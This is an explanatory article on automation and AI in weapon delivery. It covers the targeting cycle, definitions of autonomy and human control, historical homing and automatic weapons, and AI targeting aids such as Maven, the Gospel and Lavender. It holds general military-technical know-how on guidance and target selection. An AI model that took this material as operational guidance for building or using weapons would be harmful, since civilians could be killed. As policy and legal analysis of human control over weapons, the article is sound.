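# AI in weapon delivery and the requirement for human control and moral judgement

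## What do autonomy and human control mean in a weapon?

Weapon delivery means getting a munition from its launcher to its target, including navigation, guidance and release. Armed forces have automated parts of this work since the Second World War. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for targets, recommend strikes and steer drones through the last part of an attack. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much of an attack a machine should carry out alone and whether a person must always make the decision to kill.

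Some of that disagreement is about words. "Autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and people stretch it to cover almost anything that works without constant human control. It helps to set the label aside at first and ask who does what during an attack, and when.

### One attack from start to finish

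The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to checking what the attack did to it. US planners generally begin detailed work on a scheduled attack 72 hours ahead. Targets that turn up too late for the schedule go through a compressed version of the cycle, sometimes in minutes. In the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this compressed version, which airmen call the kill chain, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

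Suppose an air force is hunting mobile rocket launchers, and a surveillance drone films a long vehicle on a farm track. This is the *find* step. Commanders have already decided what the sensors should look for and where. An analyst might spot the vehicle in the video, or software might flag it. A fixed program might flag every object longer than ten metres, while a learned model might flag whatever resembles the launchers in its training images.

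To *fix* the target, the staff confirm what the vehicle is and where it is, precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. A fixed program can calculate its coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle, and a learned model can attach a label and a confidence score ("launcher, 87 per cent"). Air Force doctrine separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. An image model's label mainly helps to identify the type. *Tracking* then keeps sensors on the vehicle as it moves, which software can do with little help until the vehicle disappears under trees. If the staff lose the track, they may have to fix the target again, or even find it again.

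The *target* step is often the longest. The staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people nearby, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and get approval. A fixed program can compare coordinates with the no-strike list or draw a blast radius, and a learned model can rank the options. A commander has the authority to approve and may delegate it, in some cases as far down as the aircrew. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and reported by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

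In the *engage* step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack. The crew then release the weapon, and its computer usually steers it from there. In the *assess* step, sensors capture new images of the site. Software can compare these with the earlier images, and people decide whether to strike again.

US commanders distinguish between AI that supports this chain and AI that controls it, as Task & Purpose reported in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The distinction is easy to state and hard to apply, because a machine can take over part of a step and leave the rest to people. Engineers can automate five functions more or less separately:

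- Navigation takes the aircraft or munition from one place to another.
- Guidance steers it onto a target that somebody has already chosen.
- Target recognition puts a label on what the sensor picks up, such as "tank" or "bus".
- Target selection settles on this particular tank as the thing to attack.
- Release fires or detonates the weapon.

The dispute over autonomy in weapons is mostly about selecting targets and releasing weapons, not navigation. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides selection into stages. Before launch, people choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile that the weapon will match against, and set how confident a match must be. The machine may be left only to pick out the individual object. With the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area searching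 for radars, people decide that hostile radars are targets and the weapon selects which one to hit. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

### Written rules and learned models

The Harpy's library is close to the older kind of automation, in which engineers write down what the machine should react to. For example, a ship's defensive gun might be set to engage anything that flies faster than 250 metres a second on a course that will pass within 500 metres of the ship. Anyone can read this rule and work out what the gun will do, including its mistakes. The rule is crude, and the gun would engage a friendly jet that met both conditions, but the crew can foresee this and warn pilots to stay clear.

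Machine learning replaces the written rule with examples. Engineers collect many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels. No one specifies what a tank looks like, so the model relies on whatever features separated tanks from everything else in those images, which might be the gun barrel or the sand underneath. Either feature works while conditions resemble the training images. In snow, in a ruined street, or when the enemy has bolted a pipe to a tractor to imitate a gun barrel, these features no longer reliably indicate a tank, but the model's confidence score may still be high. Testers can try many such conditions, but they cannot identify the failures by inspecting the model, as they could by reading the gun's rule.

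The SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode of this kind. It learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and matches them against what its camera picks up. Sari observes in the Lieber Institute article that the matching relies on proxies for the legally relevant features. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asks for proof that the proxies are dependable. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backs rules that would require testing in realistic and variable surroundings, and identification and selection functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable".

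A weapon's surroundings matter a great deal. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, contrasts the open sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street in a city at war. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and concludes that the problem is a lack of judgement, which more data will not fix. That seems too broad for the street as a whole, since telling a broom from a rifle is an ordinary recognition task that better training images should help with. It is more persuasive for the child, because the same picture fits all four explanations and only information from outside the picture can settle which is right.

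### Semi-autonomous, supervised, autonomous

Most discussions start from the US definitions in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is the standard example. The crew choose a ship and launch the missile, which later switches on its seeker and homes in. It counts as semi-autonomous because the crew time and aim the shot so that the ship they chose is very likely the only target the seeker can find.

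An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. In *operator-supervised* systems, a subset of autonomous systems, the machine selects targets and fires, but an operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's defences against a salvo of missiles can work this way, since the crew may have no time to approve each shot.

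Writers outside the Pentagon more often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon needs approval for each attack. A person *on* the loop can stop the weapon, and a person *out of* the loop can neither approve its attacks nor stop it once it is active. These terms correspond only roughly to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and unsupervised autonomous categories. The crew that fired the missile at the ship were in the loop, but they may have had no way to call the missile back.

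The same weapon can also fit more than one category. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop, as Just Security notes. Under the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, whether the Altius counts as autonomous depends largely on how the military intends to use it. A United Nations expert group that met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, used a different test. At its final session in 2026, the Chair recorded that the group's working definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. Nigeria supported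 the wording as clear and "technologically neutral", according to another United Nations transcript. Under that definition, a drone that could complete an attack alone is autonomous even if its operators never let it do so.

Weapons are harder to classify when it is unclear whether a person chose the target. In an example from Just Security, aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The US directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm looks semi-autonomous. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they could equally well be described as finishing off a group that people chose or as choosing for themselves within a class, "tanks around here". A class of targets is not a specific target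 group, so on the second description the swarm became an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

The UN wording has the same gap. The Chair distinguished a formation that military personnel had identified themselves from a category within which the system picks its own targets. The scattered tanks fall between the two, and governments have reasons to classify them as one or the other, because the definition determines which weapons any later rules will cover. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not exclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. A government with that view could treat the search for stray tanks as part of the brigade commander's original decision.

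Delegations disagree even about the verbs in the definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2025 several wanted it to cover weapons that "select and engage" targets, while a few insisted on adding "identify", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded. If a weapon must do all three to count as autonomous, a government could say that its analysts had already identified the tanks a swarm would attack, so the swarm falls outside the definition. Sari would close that loophole by treating identification as part of selection. The group kept "identify", and Israel welcomed a further addition, "with lethal force", according to a United Nations transcript.

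### Three duties in the law of war

Whatever the label, anyone who uses a weapon in war has to respect three duties that come up throughout the debate.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become military through use. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and a protected object once it goes back to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same throughout, so a model that identified buses without error would still not establish whether anyone may attack it.

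*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the rocket launcher in the earlier example stood beside an apartment block and was about to fire on a town, destroying it might justify some risk to the block's residents. If it had broken down and its crew had left, the same bomb and the same risk might be unlawful. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, and somebody has to weigh them.

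*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to reduce mistakes and harm: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and the timing with civilians in mind, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Waiting until the residents have left the apartment block would be a precaution. Verification applies to the particular object because, as Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article, an attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

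### Control and moral judgement

A person controls a weapon if they can make it attack, hold off or stop. Making a moral judgement about its use means working out whether a particular attack ought to happen, given who may die and for what purpose. The law of war guides that judgement but does not settle it, since an officer may think a lawful attack is wrong. People often treat control and judgement as the same thing, but a person can easily have one without exercising the other.

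Ramos had about as much control as a commander can have. In August 2009, the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos tells the story to argue for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in close combat, but by itself it supports only the narrower claim that a person can have full control, care about getting it right, and still decide wrongly on bad information.

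An operator can also have control without exercising any judgement. Someone with an abort button and plenty of time may still approve each target simply because the system presents it. It is also possible to exercise judgement without having enough control. An officer may think hard before sending a Harpy into an area, consider the civilians there and conclude that the attack is justified. If a radar then starts transmitting from a hospital car park, and the officer has no link to the weapon, the officer cannot stop it from attacking.

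Policy language tends to emphasise control more than moral judgement. Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person has enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee tried to define it in a draft law in June 2026, but much of the committee's list consists of means of control (supervision by operators, ways to intervene, manual fallbacks and monitoring data), which an operator could have without ever asking whether the attack was right.

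## How long have weapons guided themselves to their targets?

None of these definitions existed in 1943, when the American and German navies began firing torpedoes that steered themselves towards the sound of a ship. Over the following decades, engineers had machines take over more of the crew's work, such as locating the weapon, deciding when to fire and, in a few cases, choosing the target. Both sides in the present dispute appeal to this history. How far it supports either side depends on what each weapon sensed, what rule it followed, what people had already decided, and how large an area and how much time they gave it to operate.

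### Torpedoes that steered by sound

In 1941, an ordinary torpedo held a set depth and a straight course, so it missed if the target turned. Late that year, the US Navy asked civilian scientists whether an aircraft could drop a torpedo that would follow a submerged submarine by its noise. Bell Telephone Laboratories and a Harvard laboratory developed competing versions and shared what they learned. The resulting torpedo, the Mark 24 or "Fido", sank its first German submarine in May 1943.

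The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes a simple mechanism. Four underwater microphones sat around the middle of the torpedo, on the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a propeller to the left produced a stronger signal in the left microphone. A circuit subtracted one side's signal from the other's and turned the rudder towards the stronger side. The larger the difference, the further the rudder turned. A second circuit steered the torpedo up and down in the same way. The torpedo circled at a fixed depth until the noise was loud enough to follow. Its battery lasted about ten minutes at 12 knots, or some 4,000 yards, according to Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer writing for the Naval Submarine League.

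The aircrew decided that a submarine was there and was worth attacking. After the splash nobody could call the torpedo back, and it would follow any propeller that was loud enough. Pelick recounts that one test model followed a distant fishing boat and vanished. The designers therefore added a ceiling: if the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over again to keep it away from surface ships. Allied aircraft also did not drop it when working with surface escorts. Even so, a Fido once chased the British carrier HMS Biter. Fidos sank 37 submarines by the end of the war.

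Germany's T5 torpedo used the same principle against convoy escorts. Its designers tuned it to the propeller noise of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The firing submarine was noisy too, so the T5 ran straight for 400 metres before its acoustic system took over, and crews had standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop their engines. WW2DB, a history site, notes speculation that the submarine U-972 was sunk by its own torpedo. In both navies, safety depended partly on a fixed rule inside the weapon and partly on people keeping friendly propellers out of its way.

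### Missiles that checked their position

Engineers automated much of the flight of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, but not the choice of target. The missile navigates by inertial guidance, calculating its position from measurements of its own acceleration. Small errors build up along the way, so it also needs to check its position against something outside. One method is terrain contour matching, which the aircraft company Chance-Vought first proposed in the late 1950s (Golden, 1980, *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)*). A radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground under the missile, and a computer finds the place on a stored map where the heights match.

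The Tomahawk also compares pictures for greater precision. Irani and Christ (1994) explain the method, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped to develop, in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*. Weeks or months before a launch, an analyst picks a scene along the route, and software reduces a reconnaissance photograph of it to a coarse map of black and white squares. As the missile nears the scene, its camera takes several frames and its computer reduces them in the same way. The computer then tries each frame at every position on the map and counts the squares that match. The position with the most matches is probably the right one.

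The best match can also be the wrong one, since shadows move and trees lose their leaves. An early version of the system therefore took three frames and compared the positions they gave with the missile's known speed, height and attitude. If at least two were consistent, the missile corrected its course. Otherwise it ignored all three. A later version shifted the match counts to allow for the missile's movement and added them, so that the true position stood out even when no single frame revealed it.

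People chose the target, the route and the scenes, and analysts estimated beforehand how reliably each scene would work. The missile might then fly hundreds of miles with nobody steering it. Distance from the operator is a poor guide to how much of the decision a machine has taken over. The Tomahawk had far more space than Fido but less to decide, because it was guided to a place. If the enemy had moved the launcher and a bus had parked on the same spot, the matching would have worked equally well.

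### Weapons that fire by themselves

The CAPTOR mine could launch an attack without a person choosing the moment. CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was the US Navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War. An aircraft or submarine laid it in deep water, anchored to the sea floor with a homing torpedo inside. Its sonar listened passively, and its computer could distinguish a submarine's sound from a surface ship's, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a Navy patrol squadron. When a submarine came close, the mine released the torpedo, which attacked only submerged targets.

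Planners decided where to lay the CAPTOR mine and that it would target submarines. They did not know which submarine it would attack or when, and it could wait for months. The mine could distinguish submarines from ships but not hostile submarines from friendly ones, so the navy had to keep its own boats away. The navy has since retired CAPTOR. Its planned successor, Hammerhead, has remote control, which Marine Technology Magazine (2024) lists as one of two important differences from the older mine.

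Automatic guns are older than CAPTOR. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and the operating principle has not fundamentally changed since, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The best-known descendant is the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that protects a ship from missiles at close range. Its radar tracks an approaching object, and its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship on its present path, and whether its speed is within a range that the crew can adjust. The gun fires only if the object meets these criteria. A commander decides to switch the system on and can stop it, but each engagement, in the air or on the water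 near the ship, lasts seconds.

Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, and Patriot, a land-based missile battery, extend this kind of defence over a much larger area. SIPRI explains that air-defence systems of this type generally have one mode with the operator in the loop and a fully automatic mode with the operator on the loop. Patriot crews choose the mode based on the threat and how soon it will arrive, while Aegis crews use the fully automatic mode only against anti-ship cruise missiles.

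The larger area contains civilian and friendly aircraft, so operators load their flight paths into the system and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile-defence systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. A correct answer identifies a friend, but an aircraft that does not answer may be an airliner or an ally with a broken transponder. Crews using Aegis and Patriot have shot down civilian and friendly aircraft by mistake.

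### Weapons that search for a target

The Israeli Harpy searches for its targets, unlike the weapons described so far, which either attacked something the crew had found or waited for a target to approach. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, where its forces had used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles against air defences. Its operators choose the search area and the types of radar, and it attacks a signal that matches. A later model, the Harpy NG, can also follow rules about which type to attack first and can stay in the air for nine hours.

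Israel has exported the Harpy and related weapons widely, but as of 2017 SIPRI had found only four types of loitering weapon in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli. Three also had a mode in which an operator could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it attacked Armenian forces with one of them, the Harop, in 2016. The United States, Britain and Germany had all started developing similar weapons but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over letting a machine pick targets. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

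Britain's Brimstone missile searches for its own targets. Britain conceived it for use against massed formations of enemy tanks, according to FlightGlobal, and it entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005. The crew assign it an area after checking for civilians and friendly troops. The missile's radar then produces detailed images of the ground, and its software compares them with stored signatures of armoured vehicles and ignores anything that does not match. Missiles fired together can also divide the targets between them. Nobody picks the individual tank, but the missile can search only during its one short flight.

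Brimstone was designed to find tanks, but Britain's enemies in Afghanistan and Iraq drove pickup trucks. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that a pickup full of insurgents looks much the same to the missile's radar as a school bus full of children. SIPRI cites a report that the missile could recognise buses and cars as invalid targets. These accounts can both be true, because Brimstone could tell a bus from a tank by its shape but could not use shape to identify an enemy who drove civilian vehicles. In May 2008 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that kept a person involved, according to Army Technology. The makers added a laser seeker so that the missile could follow a laser spot that someone held on the target. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) still lists the original fire-and-forget mode alongside two modes that use the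 laser.

The matching problem is easier at sea because ships are large and have distinctive outlines. Operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile build infrared models of enemy ships from photographs, and the missile compares these with what its seeker detects. The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) does something similar where an enemy is jamming satellite navigation and radio links. In one test reported by Defense Media Network, the missile detected three target ships by their radio emissions, identified the one people had chosen in advance, and began the attack by itself. An infrared seeker then guided it to a chosen point on the hull.

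### Have armed forces used AI in weapons for decades?

The engineers and historians who describe these weapons mostly don't call them AI, though people often cite them as evidence that AI has guided weapons for decades. The Naval Submarine League's history describes torpedoes of Fido's generation as seeking their targets "autonomously", and Irani and Christ call the Tomahawk "autonomously guided". SIPRI prefers "automatic" for air defences. It adds that target-recognition software has relied since the 1970s on comparing a signal with a stored template, which is technically closer to basic automation than to autonomy. Fido had no computer and steered using voltages, amplifiers and relays.

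LRASM is the exception, though sources label it differently. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page by the Navy command that buys the missile, refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms". BAE Systems (2013), which makes the seeker, announced a successful "autonomous missile test". DSIAC's *Anti-ship Cruise Missile Tracks Target's Radar Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news item on a US defence information site that draws on the magazine Popular Mechanics, says the missile destroys ships "using onboard AI". None of the three says whether the software contains a learned model, so LRASM is weak evidence for the claim.

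If "AI" means machine learning, the claim is wrong for most of this period. SIPRI found in 2017 that armed forces had used machine learning in target recognition only in experiments, and thought that fielded weapons were unlikely to have it soon. But in June 2025 Ukraine used drones with machine learning to select, identify and strike targets deep inside Russia, according to *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), an interview with the Edinburgh law professor Nehal Bhuta. Fleming distinguishes "first-wave" systems, which respond to programmed signals in narrow settings, from the AI-enabled systems of the past ten years.

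AI has always included some programs with hand-written rules, but counting them makes the claim much less useful. If three checks on speed and direction count as AI, then the Phalanx's long service is little evidence of how a learned model would behave, because engineers cannot predict such a model's mistakes by reading a rule. Armed forces have used *automatic target selection* for decades, and that is the fact that matters for whether machines may choose targets at all.

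### Why automatic defence met little resistance

Speed was the main reason for making defences automatic. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time an officer would have to notice it, judge it hostile and order the gun to fire, and the gun would still have to hit it. Tanks have even less time. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, according to figures that SIPRI cites. No person can approve a shot that quickly. The only alternative to an automatic defence is no defence, and an undefended ship may lose its whole crew.

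The targets also made the decision easier. An incoming missile has nobody on board, cannot surrender and has no civilian use. Its speed and path nearly prove what it is, so a simple rule gets most cases right. If the gun fires at nothing, the ship usually loses only some ammunition. And because the gun protects one ship, the commander can know what else is nearby and switch it off when a friendly helicopter approaches. Automatic air defences spread widely, and SIPRI counted 89 countries that had them. US policy still exempts some supervised defences from its extra reviews.

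On land, even defensive systems have met more doubt. The land version of the Phalanx engages only projectiles in the air, whereas the ship's version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land. The United States pioneered automatic defences for tanks but had not formally fielded any by 2017, partly because many of them fire explosives that could hurt civilians or friendly soldiers near the tank. These systems had to react as quickly as those at sea, but the need for speed could not by itself settle whether they were acceptable with people nearby.

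The argument is weaker still for attacks on people. An operator usually has more than ten seconds to respond to a person walking along a street, and where time is short because someone is already shooting, the soldiers under fire can shoot back. A person's speed and direction also don't show whether they are a fighter. Robotic sentry guns, for example, which Israel and South Korea have built to guard borders and bases, detect people by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to carry out the whole process by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and fire the gun manually. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen that mode.

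Some of the old reasoning applies to places such as a fenced border strip with no civilians in it, which resembles the water around a ship. Some lawyers think a fully automatic gun could be lawful there. A town is different because people come and go, so what the commander knew about the area in the morning may be wrong by noon.

### What the precedent proves

One reading of this history is that autonomy in weapons is old and manageable. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that weapons already use autonomy to identify and rank targets, home in on them and time a shot. It found that at least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences against attacks too fast for people to respond to. It criticises arguments that compare future weapons with an "idealized version of human control" that does not exist in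 real wars. Fido supports this point. The aircrew could not see the submarine or stop the torpedo and had to rely on a circuit, yet few people now think they did wrong.

People may instead have tolerated the old systems because their autonomy was limited. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that earlier weapons were either under remote control or autonomous "within a very narrow scope", while the new ones are meant to remove large numbers of people from the battlefield. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* also calls the new weapons "a radical change in the nature of warfare".

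Nearly all the old systems were narrow in that they attacked a type of target that a sensor could recognise by a simple physical feature, in a place with few civilians. Some were not narrow in how long they could operate, since CAPTOR waited for months and the Harpy NG can search for hours. The Harpy is also a partial exception on location, because an army can put a radar in a town. It has been in service since the early 1990s, which counts somewhat against the idea that only very limited systems were ever acceptable. But three other governments cancelled their versions, so the Harpy's service hardly shows that armed forces in general were comfortable with such weapons.

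The precedents refute the claim that letting a machine select a target is new. Almost none of these systems selected people, or vehicles that civilians also drive, so they do not show that a machine can do so safely. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, notes in Foreign Affairs (2024) that armed forces have used partial autonomy in limited, defensive circumstances since the 1980s. He still wants new rules, and warns that without limits wars could expand beyond human control.

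Brimstone is the most informative case. The missile worked as its designers intended, but when the surroundings changed, the Royal Air Force put a person back in the loop. This supports both the view that the original was acceptable because it was narrow and the view that armed forces can manage autonomy, since nobody had to force the change on them. But over Afghanistan a British crew could usually wait and keep a laser on the target, because the enemy had no serious air defences and could not jam their equipment. Keeping a person involved is much harder against an enemy that has both capabilities, and the US Navy wanted LRASM for use against such an enemy.

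## How does AI now help armies choose targets?

When the Royal Air Force added a laser seeker to Brimstone, it again gave a person a role in the last seconds of the attack. Much of the AI that armed forces have adopted since 2017 is used far earlier, when headquarters staff are deciding what to attack. These programs, called *decision-support systems*, analyse data and recommend targets or actions, but they do not fire weapons.

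The best-documented AI system that helps armies choose targets is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents to describe how it works.

### From sensor to approval

Suppose the air force hunting rocket launchers now has to search a whole country. Its drones, satellites, radars and radio intercepts produce data in different formats. The software first *fuses* the data by converting it and putting it on one map, so that a satellite picture of a farm and a radio call from the same farm appear together. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version of Maven that drew on 179 data sources. Analysts had previously collected this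 kind of data from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

A trained model then searches the images. When part of a picture resembles a launcher, the software draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. A system that looks for people might instead rate each person from 1 to 100 on how closely their phone records resemble those of known fighters. Officers then decide how high a score makes someone a possible target.

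Maven's users can then generate lists of candidate targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). For each target, another algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

Finally, a person chooses an option and orders the strike in the same program. Sensors film the result, and the system can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The system covers the whole kill chain, from *find* to *assess*, except the release and flight of the weapon.

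Mistakes can build up from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes these systems in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as several algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws. Suppose a system links a phone to a person, scores that person and locates the phone, and gets each step right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who checks each step can catch many of these errors, but an officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which step went wrong.

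### What language models add

Maven's older models find objects in images. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, can answer questions and write plans in ordinary language. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to classified military networks. Maven then used Claude for its language functions, though the Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use.

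Language models help Maven's users with clerical work, such as analysing documents they upload and looking up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. They also help with tasks closer to the decision to attack. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action.

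Image models mainly identify types of object, but a language model can also suggest what the enemy is doing with them. For example, it might connect five nights of truck visits to a farm with an intercepted call, and suggest that the farm is a supply point for rockets. This claim is harder to check than an image model's label, which an analyst can compare with the picture. The analyst would have to go back through the detections and the call and consider other explanations, such as a harvest.

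An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles much of Maven's image analysis, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official's estimates of speed do not measure whether the extra targets were the right ones.

### Project Maven since 2017

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, recounts Manson's reporting that the military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

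Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is inside, as happened in one early case. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American sensors were watching the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim, then opened a second review and never released the results. If the survivor's account is true, detecting a vehicle that observers had missed led to an attack on farm labourers that would not otherwise have happened.

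Project Maven grew from a set of image models into the platform that Palantir now runs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell of more than 2,000 people that many regard as the most efficient in US history. This compares exercises with a real war, so it is better evidence of how much work the software saves than of how well it would choose targets in combat.

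The number of Maven users has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). This growth is roughly in line with Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps widened access from 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Not all of these people choose targets, since the platform also handles intelligence and planning. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become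 a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used at least two such systems in Gaza. The Israeli military has publicly described one of them, the Gospel, which lists buildings and other structures to attack. By December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. The military said the Gospel had helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Israeli officers have also said such tools produce as many targets in days as used to take a year (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

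Lavender reportedly rates people, and far more about it is disputed. Some of the evidence comes from a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that uses machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something that relies on the same technology.

The tool uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give it records of people the army already believes to be militants, which serve as positive examples. Everyone else's records are unlabelled. The tool looks for features that are more common among the positive examples and gives higher scores to other people who share them. These features might include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or often changing phones or addresses.

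The program has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from, so it cannot directly learn what distinguishes a fighter from a civilian with similar habits. War makes them harder to tell apart, because people whose homes have been destroyed change addresses, lose phones or lend them to relatives. A feature that was unusual before the war may then apply to half a neighbourhood.

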